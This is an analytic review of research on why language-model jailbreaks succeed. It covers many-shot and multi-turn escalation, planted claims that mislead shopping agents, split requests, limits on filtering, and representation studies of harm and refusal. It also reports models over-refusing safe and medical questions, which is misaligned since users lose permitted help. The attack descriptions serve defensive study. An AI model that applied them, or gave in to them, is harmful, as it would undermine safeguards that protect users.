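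Attacks succeeded more often when the context conveyed more of the request's meaning, but the size of the effect varied by model. Between the contexts that conveyed least and those that conveyed most, the share of fully harmful answers rose by 22.5 percentage points on one model and by only 1.3 on another. The context has to convey enough for the model to answer the real request but not so much that the model refuses, and for some models the range that meets both conditions may be narrow.

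### Many-shot jailbreaking

A prompt can also establish a pattern of answers. In 2023, the longest text a model could take in at once grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used the extra room for hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse. A customer of the bookshop could similarly write hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant gives away the endings of other novels, then ask about the protected one.

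The researchers had a model without refusal training write the exchanges, then shuffled them, added the real request at the end and sent everything as a single prompt. On Claude 2.0, then a leading Anthropic model, five exchanges had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The success rate was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens. In a test of yes-or-no questions about malevolent traits, about 128 exchanges were enough for the attack to work on models from four developers.

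The examples didn't have to be about the same subject as the request. When the request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture of every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. The models therefore seem to pick up a general pattern of complying when the examples are varied enough.

The effect of adding examples followed a power law. If *P* is the probability of a harmful answer after *n* examples, then on average

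$$-\log P = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The left side is large when a harmful answer is unlikely and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. *C* sets the starting point, α controls how quickly further examples take effect, and *K* is a lower limit on the left side. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of changing *C* or α. In the first column of results, *C* is 8, α is 0.5 and *K* is 0.

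| Examples | Harmful answer | With *C* doubled | With α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

Doubling *C* makes a harmful answer to a short prompt extremely unlikely, but an attacker can offset this by using four times as many examples. Halving α forces the attacker to square the original number of examples, from 64 to 4,096 for instance.

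Safety training mostly raised *C*. Harmful answers to short prompts became rarer as training progressed, but adding examples remained just as effective. Anil and colleagues then trained models to give harmless answers to attack prompts with up to ten examples, and tested them on prompts with up to 30. *C* rose again, and α hardly changed. Larger models tended to have a higher α, so they learned the pattern from fewer examples.

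The same kind of law described how models improve on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, when the prompt contains more examples. The researchers took this as some evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning, and warned that it might be hard to block without damaging that ability. An easy defense, placing warnings before and after the user's text, cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, while placing examples of refusals before the text only cut it to 54%. The researchers didn't test how the warnings affected responses to harmless prompts.

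A later experiment weakened the conclusion that training can only delay the attack. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, retrained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on about 4,000 prompts, some of them ordinary conversations and others attacks with 8 to 65 examples, each followed by a proper answer. After that, adding examples to an attack had much less effect, and on some sets of questions it had none. The attack almost never worked at the longest length tested, which was 48 examples for most sets. The model also refused fewer harmless requests and could still learn harmless tasks from examples.

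The longer attacks in the training data may explain why this worked when the earlier attempt failed, although the models also differed. Some of the weakness may remain. The researchers projected that, on one set of harmful questions, the retrained model would start to fail at about 256 examples, in a prompt about four times as long as the longest they could test.

### Examples as evidence

The mixture theory of characters could explain why the effect of examples accumulates, since each harmful answer in the prompt would count as evidence for a character who complies. Two groups have tested this idea by fitting formulas based on Bayes' rule to models' behaviour.

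*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. According to its fitted formula, this training reduced the initial weight of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the weight still rose close to its maximum. That agrees with Anil and colleagues' findings on *C* and α. However, on seven models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, three formulas that don't assume Bayesian reasoning fitted about equally well. The paper therefore concludes only that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning.

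*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* makes a more demanding prediction. It combines examples in the prompt with steering, which means adding a direction to the model's representations while it runs. If *N* is the number of examples and *m* the strength of the steering, the formula is

$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{p} + a\,m,$$

where *b* is the starting point, γ and *p* describe how evidence builds up, and *a* is the effect of steering. Steering should therefore act like a head start. Suppose *b* is −4, γ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.5. Without steering, the odds become even after 64 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the logarithm reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 144.

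The researchers tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples of a character giving, for instance, psychopathic or nihilistic answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used to fit it, and it predicted well how many examples it would take for the model to switch to the character's answers. This supports the idea that text in the prompt and changes to the model's internal state (steering) can act on the same underlying quantity. But the test only measured whether the model would agree with a statement, the formula described average behaviour, and steering had no clear effect in some other models. It may also be easier to get a model to agree with a nasty statement than to write harmful instructions.

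*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) offers a rival account, in which the examples act as a kind of temporary retraining that makes the model's behaviour drift. As a defence, it proposes adding one fixed demonstration of safe behaviour to the prompt. Under simple Bayesian updating, where every example counts equally, one safe example among hundreds of harmful ones should barely matter. If a single demonstration protects models reliably, that would favour the drift account, or at least a version of updating in which some examples count for far more than others.

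### Gradual escalation

In a long conversation, the attacker can build on the model's real answers instead of inventing them. Each message refers back to what the model has already written and asks for slightly more than the previous message did.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined how a multi-turn jailbreak changes the way a model represents its final answer. They used Llama 3 8B and a version with circuit breakers, extra training that alters the model's representations of harmful content so much that it can't continue the answer. In its developers' tests, this defence had cut the average success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8%. Automated escalation over up to ten turns still succeeded in 54.2% of attempts.

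The researchers trained a classifier on single-message requests to tell a model's representations of harmful answers from those of harmless ones. It was more than 99% accurate on examples it hadn't seen. For the final answers from five successful escalations, they then varied only how much of the preceding conversation the model received. When the model received only the last message, the classifier usually labelled many of the words in the answer as harmful. Adding one earlier exchange generally reduced that share sharply, and with the full conversation the classifier labelled most of the words as harmless. When a direct request replaced the conversation, the representations of the same answer moved back towards those of harmful answers.

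This is some of the most direct evidence that context changes how a model represents identical words. It also helps explain why the circuit breakers failed, since the model had learned to react to representations that the conversation never produced. However, the classifier was trained only on single-message requests, so its label of "harmless" might partly reflect unfamiliar input. The detailed analysis also covers only five conversations, all successful attacks, on two versions of one small model.

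The researchers also pasted each whole conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier answers as the model's own. The representations hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. The model therefore wasn't complying mainly to stay consistent with its earlier answers.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested four newer models that had resisted every single-message attack, this time splitting each request into four parts spread over a conversation. Even with a monitor checking the conversation, success rates ranged from 5.0% for OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Resistance to single messages was therefore a poor guide to resistance in conversation. The study attributes the risk to safety training that covered only single-message refusals, an explanation that fits the coverage view. Context may change how a model represents a request, but whether the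 model complies also depends on whether its training included conversations of that kind.

*MultiBreak* (2026) reports that prompts which look harmless alone can work as attacks in a dialogue, and that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns increases. The single-message prompts in that comparison came from a different attack method, so the difference in success rates isn't due to the number of turns alone.

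Multi-turn attacks sometimes succeed on the first message. In a very small test, *ADVERSA* (2026) ran an automated attacker through five conversations with each of three leading models. The attacker succeeded twice with Claude Opus 4.6 and once each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three of these four successes came in response to the first message. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first, then complied after the attacker reframed the request.

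Comparing such figures across studies is risky. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare them, because studies differ in their requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules. These differences are large enough to change how the attacks rank. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks under equal conditions and found that some lost much of their advantage once they had no more turns and retries than the others.

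### Claims planted in what an agent reads

An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks such as shopping, reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, and anyone who controls some of that text can supply context. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, studied agents that buy products through AP2, a Google payment protocol. In one attack, a merchant offers two products that both suit the user and adds to a listing a factual claim that favours the more expensive one. The claim contains no instruction, and the purchase passes every check in the protocol because the agent buys a real product at the displayed price.

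This shows how far surrounding text can determine a model's decision when nothing in that text looks like an attack. It isn't strictly a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't teach models to refuse to buy the more expensive of two products. The table gives the share of 90 scenarios in which the model recommended the more expensive product, excluding answers that were cut off.

| Model | Recommended the dearer product |
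|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

All 17 Google models the researchers tested fell between the two Flash-Lite models, and the more capable ones were not reliably safer. The attack also worked in 30 of 30 trials on one unrelated agent system and 29 of 30 on another. Without the planted sentence, neither system chose the more expensive product in any of 30 trials.

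Wording also affected the recommendation. The researchers put the two products on a web page and had Google's consumer assistant read it, with 12 trials for each version. With no added claim, the assistant never recommended the more expensive product. A remark about the cheaper product's stock changed the recommendation in 7 trials, and a remark that the cheaper product was too small changed it in 11. The assistant chose the more expensive product every time when the page described it as equal or better on every point the user had asked about, or as the successor to a discontinued model.

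Plain statements seem to be harder for models to resist than commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an explicit instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios but accepted a factual claim in 9 of 32, although the two sets of scenarios weren't matched. Developers train models to distrust commands that appear in web pages and documents, but a statement about a product's stock doesn't contain a command.

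A human shopper might well believe a seller who says a product has been discontinued, so accepting the claim isn't obviously a failure to understand it. The agent's mistake is to treat a claim as fact when it comes from someone who stands to gain from it. Claude Opus 5 usually avoided this by checking availability with the merchant, suggesting a third product, or declining to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand.

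The consumer assistant also responded differently depending on where the text came from. It rejected the most effective sentence in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted the same sentence from a web page. A premium version of the assistant accepted the claim from the page in 11 of 13 trials. In one of the other two, it correctly described the text as a test of whether planted content could mislead it.

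## The view that a request's text does not settle its intent

The shopping agents that Louck and colleagues tested could not tell from a product page whether its author was honest. A chatbot has the same difficulty with its users. A question about which common medicines are dangerous together might come from a nurse, a novelist or a poisoner, and all three might use the same words. On this view, some jailbreaks succeed even though the model interprets the request correctly, because it also has to judge the sender, which no reader could do reliably from the text.

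A request can also be hard to judge because its wording is ambiguous, as in "kill the lights", or because it is one harmless part of a harmful whole, which the model can't recognise without seeing the other parts. A careful reader can resolve most ambiguous wording, so the case for this view rests on unknown purposes and requests split into harmless parts.

### Ambiguous wording and over-refusal

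*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models refuse safe questions that sound dangerous. The researchers wrote 250 such questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others use figures of speech or ask about violence in video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing a few words of the safe ones, so that a question about ending a computer process became one about killing a person. They labelled all the models' answers by hand.

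| Model | Safe questions, fully refused | Safe questions, partly refused | Unsafe questions, fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute refusals of safe requests to lexical overfitting, in which certain words trigger a refusal whatever the sentence means. That may not be the whole explanation. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in a safe context, such as a game, even though it mostly recognised the context.

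The same trade-off appears in a much larger comparison. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) included XSTest among four tests of over-refusal in *aiXamine*, a study of more than 120 models. They found that stronger safety training tended to bring more over-refusal, and that a model could score 99.3 out of 100 for safety while refusing one in three harmless requests.

A model can still refuse legitimate specialist questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Three other models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in the text-only tests. Fable 5 was 96.6% accurate on the MedQA questions it answered, so a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain its refusals.

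*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that targeted an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or tightly controlled organism. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more of the benign prompts than its predecessors did, but was no better at picking out the risky ones. Because every model received the same text, most of the spread in refusal rates must come from the models and the safeguards around them, including how much risk each developer accepts.

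### How well models notice ambiguity

A model that missed double meanings could refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, tested whether models recognize ambiguity, using 1,645 pairs of sentences, about a third of them ambiguous. "John and Anna are married", for example, can mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse. The researchers asked models to spell out the possible readings. Human reviewers judged the best model, GPT-4, correct in 32% of cases, compared with about 90% for the readings that linguists had written for the dataset.

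When online workers were shown possible interpretations of a sentence written out, on average 93.7% of them accepted every correct one. They may have been lenient, since they also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, which were loose paraphrases made by machine translation.

*Trick or Neat* (2025) reports that most models still struggled when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous, but that simple classifiers trained on the models' representations could reliably tell. The models therefore seem to encode ambiguity but not use it well in their answers. Better use of that information might prevent mistakes about cans of coke, but it would not help with the question about medicines, which has only one reading.

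### Clear wording with an unknown purpose

Almost any question can have a bad motive behind it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs everyday queries, such as how to make fire without matches, with both a benign and a malicious reason for asking. The query alone does not show which reason applies.

People disagree about what to do with such requests. In a survey for *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), respondents considered seven requests written to look legitimate. 13.7% were inclined to refuse the one related to fraud, 34.7% the one related to cyberattacks and 66.3% the one related to bomb-making. Between 17.9% and 42.1% were neutral or unsure, depending on the request. The survey used only one request per subject, so these differences may be due to wording as well as subject, but the responses do show that human readers don't agree on a single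 correct answer for a model to match.

A simple calculation shows why the subject should matter even when the sender is unknown. Suppose a share *q* of the people who send a certain text mean harm. An answer gives each honest sender a benefit *B* and lets each dishonest one do harm *H*. A model that sees only the text must treat them all alike, and answering does more good than refusing when

$$(1-q)\,B > q\,H.$$

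If *q* is 1%, *B* is 1 and *H* is 20, the expected benefit of answering is 0.99 and the expected harm is 0.2, so the model should answer. If *H* is 1,000 instead, the expected harm is 10 and the model should refuse. Either policy treats some senders wrongly. Reading the text more carefully can't prevent this, but more information about the sender could, if the model had a way to check it.

### Requests split into harmless parts

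A customer of the bookshop could ask, in separate conversations, which guests dined together at nine, who had a key to the library and whose boots were muddy. No single answer reveals the murderer, but someone who knows how the clues fit together can work it out. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call such requests mosaic prompts. They cite an earlier example from Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots together poison someone, though each carries out a step that seems innocent to it.

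In gradual escalation, a monitor can read the whole conversation. When an attacker instead splits a harmful task into parts, each part may arrive in a different conversation, and the model would be right to call every part harmless. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests agents on this attack with 253 harmful tasks, each split into an average of six subtasks. Three independent safety classifiers checked whether the subtasks looked benign on their own.

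Splitting a request works only if the attacker knows which parts to ask for and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that supplies only single letters, where anyone who could arrange the letters into a forbidden text would already know the text. Splitting therefore helps people who understand the overall plan but lack some of the pieces. A provider can also look for patterns across a user's conversations, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing such monitoring, along with access controls, from computer security.

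### Limits on filtering by meaning

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that no filter can perfectly separate permitted texts from forbidden ones by their meaning. Part of their argument concerns programs, which chatbots can both read and write. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter that blocked all harmful programs and no others would need such an algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers.

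Their other argument covers texts of limited length and relies on encoding. Suppose the customer and the bookshop's assistant agree that "It looks like rain" means "The gardener did it". Anyone who knows the code learns the ending from the remark about rain, so a filter that forbids the ending should forbid the remark too.

The general proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code *g* the user describes. For any permitted text *x* and forbidden text *y*, there is a code with $g(y) = x$, so *x* might be an encoded version of *y*. Without information about which codes the user can read, a filter must forbid *x* too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing.

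This conclusion depends on a very strict standard, under which a text is forbidden if it could contain a hidden message. It also assumes that the filter checks only the answer. The user normally has to explain the code in a prompt, where another filter could look for it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover filters that examine prompts and answers together. Models also make mistakes when applying complicated codes, although access to a program interpreter would help them.

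Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state the limits more exactly in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They prove that, for a model that can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that take a harmful action does not. Any filter that blocks all such programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

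The theorem does not apply to a model with a maximum answer length. Such a model has finitely many possible answers, so a perfect filter exists in principle, if only as an impossibly long list. The theorem also does not imply a minimum error rate, because the infinitely many mistakes could all be on texts that hardly ever occur. Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees each action of a running program and can stop the program in time. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) derives a similar impossibility result for filters that check an agent's programs before they run, and adds that no finite blacklist can catch every dangerous program.

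Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider how much computing a filter needs. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve. A model with enough time can solve a puzzle that hides a harmful instruction and then follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one among them, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. It also uses a model built to behave this way.

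A companion result covers filters that check answers and may run longer than the model, but it assumes that harm is hard to recognise even in a finished answer. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone and has to involve the model's internals. For ordinary rephrasing and role-play, these theorems are mainly a reason to doubt promises of perfect filtering. They give little indication of how often a good filter will make mistakes on plain language.

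### Safe completions

A model can control what it writes even when it can't tell who is asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI applied this idea to GPT-5. The paper begins with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. The information would have been equally dangerous in both cases, so apparent intent was the wrong basis for the decision.

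In the new method, the model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it towards answers that earn a higher reward,

$$r = h \times s,$$

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. With invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a useful general explanation 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. For requests related to crime, the policy asks whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Intent still counts when a user states it, and the model should then refuse even general information.

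A limited answer can also change the balance between benefit and harm. In the earlier example with *H* at 1,000, suppose a limited answer keeps 60% of the benefit and 2% of the harm. The expected benefit is then 0.59 and the expected harm is 0.2, so the model can help without knowing who is asking.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, whose purpose was unclear, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3. Those models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion again improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others.

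Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the smaller models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These are good results for requests of unclear purpose, but the study didn't test attacks designed to defeat the new training.

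Limited answers are hard to get right. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. When models answered dual-use requests only in general terms, a judge model rated 58% of the answers unsafe, compared with 52% for direct answers and 19% when the models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. A general explanation can still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. The exact differences are uncertain because the models may have used these approaches on different requests, and the judge agreed with people less well on dual-use answers than on the others.

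Uppaal and colleagues also tried five wordings of each dual-use request, all equally unclear about its purpose. On average, models answered safely in all five wordings for 53% of the requests, in none for 21%, and in only some for 25%. Unknown intent can explain why a model answers or refuses a request, but not why its response changes when the request is paraphrased.

### Attacks whose purpose is plain

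Most published attacks begin with requests whose purpose is clear to almost everyone, such as those in AdvBench and HarmBench. Well-trained models refuse nearly all of these when asked directly. The annotators who checked the tasks of Uppaal and colleagues agreed that every malicious version was malicious. Some attacks add hundreds of examples of compliance to a prompt, or supply the first words of a harmful answer. Ambiguity can't explain why these attacks work, because neither addition makes the request more likely to come from someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a nurse.

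Defenders of the view can reply that some disguises change what a reasonable reader would infer about intent. A question in the past tense might come from a history student, and one set in a fictional scene might come from a writer. Röttger and colleagues class a question about staging a massacre for a television show as safe, but suggest that refusing such questions may be worthwhile if it closes an easy route for attackers. Answering them is defensible, though some attackers will benefit.

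Even so, neither the student nor the writer needs working instructions for a weapon, so a model that supplies them is making a mistake, whoever asks. The defence is more persuasive when honest users need the same details as dishonest ones. For example, a nurse needs to know which doses are dangerous, and a security tester needs to know how a software flaw works. The defence is strongest when a request is split into parts, because each answer may be harmless on its own.

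## Does the model misread a disguised request or recognise it and comply?

When the bookshop's assistant gives away the ending in the voice of the retired inspector, it may have mistaken the request for ordinary fiction, or it may have recognised that the customer wanted the ending and told him anyway. The output is the same either way, but in the first case the model needs to understand disguised requests better, and in the second it needs to refuse more reliably once it recognises them.

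Researchers examine a model's representations to try to tell whether it misread a disguised request or recognised it and complied. They say a model recognises a request as harmful if it represents the request much as it represents openly harmful ones. This measures similarity and does not show whether the model is aware of the harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the request with the last formatting token before the model's answer. The model has read the whole request by the first position, but its refusals depended partly on the formatting tokens after it. When the researchers left out these formatting tokens, refusals of openly harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2 7B and from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3 8B.

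The researchers compared what the model encodes at the end of a request and at the last formatting token. At each position, they averaged the model's representations of harmful requests it refused and, separately, of harmless requests it answered. They then compared the model's mistakes with these averages. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last formatting token, the pattern reversed. The representation at the end of the request therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the one at the last formatting token whether the model will refuse.

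Zhao and colleagues turned this into two scores, which they call the model's beliefs:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{l}_{\text{inst}},\,\mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h^{l}_{\text{inst}},\,\mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{l}_{\text{post}},\,\mu^{l}_{\text{refuse}}\big)-\cos\big(h^{l}_{\text{post}},\,\mu^{l}_{\text{accept}}\big)\Big]$$

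Here $h^{l}_{\text{inst}}$ is the representation of the request's last token at layer *l*, $h^{l}_{\text{post}}$ is that of the last formatting token, *L* is the number of layers, and each μ is the average representation of a group of requests at the same position and layer. If a request had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the harmful average and 0.5 to the harmless average in every layer, its harmfulness score would be 0.2. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful group.

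On Llama 2, the two scores mostly rose and fell together, but they diverged when the model made mistakes. Harmless requests that it refused, often because of a word like "kill", had negative harmfulness scores, while many harmful requests that it answered had positive ones.

### The reply-inversion test

Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both measured at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, this direction had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 to the refusal direction, which was measured at the last formatting token. For comparison, refused requests averaged 0.57 in similarity to the refusal direction, and accepted requests −0.14.

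A low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because directions taken from different tokens might differ for reasons unrelated to harm. Kwon (*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, 2026) found a similar value in another model and first took it as a sign that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon withdrew that interpretation after finding that refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests had lowered the value.

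Changing the model's behaviour is a better test, but ordinary requests can't separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, because adding either one made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94% for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding a direction that makes the request seem more harmful should produce "Certainly", while adding one that only makes the model more likely to refuse should produce "No".

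| Request | Change to the representations | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | No | Often "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | No | Mostly still "No" |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Certainly | Often "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Certainly | Mostly still "Certainly" |

This is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction influences how the model judges a request. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because that direction may promote words like "No", which could hide an effect on the judgement. The researchers also had to add it to every token of the prompt, because it did almost nothing when they added it only to the request.

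Recognition of harm seems to depend more on the kind of harm than refusal does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for other kinds of harm, while the equivalent figure for refusal directions was 0.89. Subtracting the matching harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" to every test request about hate or violence, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them. A model might therefore recognise disguised requests about one kind of harm and miss those about another.

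### Persuasion, templates and suffixes

Zhao and colleagues then scored three types of successful jailbreak: persuasion, templates and suffix attacks. Persuasion rewords a request and gives reasons for granting it. For example, a customer might say she teaches detective fiction and needs the ending to show her students how the author hid the clues. A template is a fixed text, often describing a character, into which the attacker inserts the request.

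Some persuasive prompts had negative harmfulness scores, so the model represented them more like harmless requests. Templates and suffixes generally produced negative refusal scores, but the harmfulness score often stayed high.

The team also used the harmfulness score as a detector, called Latent Guard, which flags a prompt if its score is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages. The table compares Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, on attacks that had succeeded against each model.

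| Model and attack | Detected by Llama Guard 3 | Detected by Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, persuasion | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3, persuasion | 6.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2, persuasion | 17.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2, templates | 76.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3, templates | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2, templates | 91.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2, suffixes | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3, suffixes | 99.2% | 91.0% |
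| Qwen2, suffixes | 97.8% | 100.0% |

Latent Guard misses prompts that the model represents as closer to harmless requests, so the last column gives a rough measure of misreading. By this measure, the models misread between 25% and 58% of the successful persuasive prompts, but at most 9% of those with suffixes. The two Llama models misread none of the templates, while Qwen2 misread nearly half, so misreading depends on the model as well as the attack.

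The detector did worse on other kinds of text. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the versions built on Llama 3 and Qwen2 caught about a third of the unsafe messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% but wrongly flagged almost two thirds of the safe ones. On a different dataset, adding a few dozen examples from that dataset raised the Qwen2 version's detection rates from 20–51% to 83–95%, depending on the kind of harm.

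One experiment separated recognition from refusal using undisguised requests. After researchers retrained a model on up to 400 examples of compliance, it began to accept harmful requests, but its harmfulness scores for them hardly changed.

### Role-play scenes and forced openings

Templates like those Zhao and colleagues tested combine several techniques. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied role-play on its own. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both in four scenes, including a military briefing and a historical case study. In four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, average refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without the scenes and fell to between 0% and 10.4% with them.

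Subtracting the average representation of the harmless requests from that of the harmful ones gives a difference associated with harm. If *r* is this difference for plain requests and δ the difference within a scene, then the share of *r* that survives is

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^{2}}.$$

A ρ of 1 means that the difference keeps its full strength in the original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains in that direction. For harmful AdvBench requests that three of the models answered only within a scene, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the formatting tokens just before the answer. When the model still refused, ρ at those tokens was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

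Part of the contrast follows from the design, because instructions placed after the request can't change how the model represents the request's words. The character and part of the scene came before the request and could have changed this, but most of the difference remained.

Adding the lost difference back just before the answer restored refusal, in some settings for every request. Chowdhury and colleagues built and tested this edit on the same requests, so that success rate is probably optimistic. Other edits undid the average effect of one ingredient. They also restored refusals, and did so on new requests, but they could make the model refuse harmless requests as well. Undoing the effect of the scene made Gemma refuse 87.4 percentage points more of the harmless requests.

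In role-play prompts, adding a character increased harmful compliance less than adding a scene or instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Adding a scene to the instructions raised compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to a scene raised it by 53.7. Adding a character to both raised it by only 12.4 points, perhaps partly because the models already complied with many of the requests without one.

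When an attacker supplies the first words of the answer, it is even clearer that the model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply. Kwon did this with four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and refusal rates fell from between 63% and 100% to at most 5%. A classifier applied to the models' representations scored the harmful requests they now answered at 0.91 to 0.98 out of 1 on average, about as high as refused requests. The forced opening comes after the request, so it cannot change how the model represented the request. The scores show that the models had already represented these requests as strongly harmful, so weak recognition doesn't explain the compliance.

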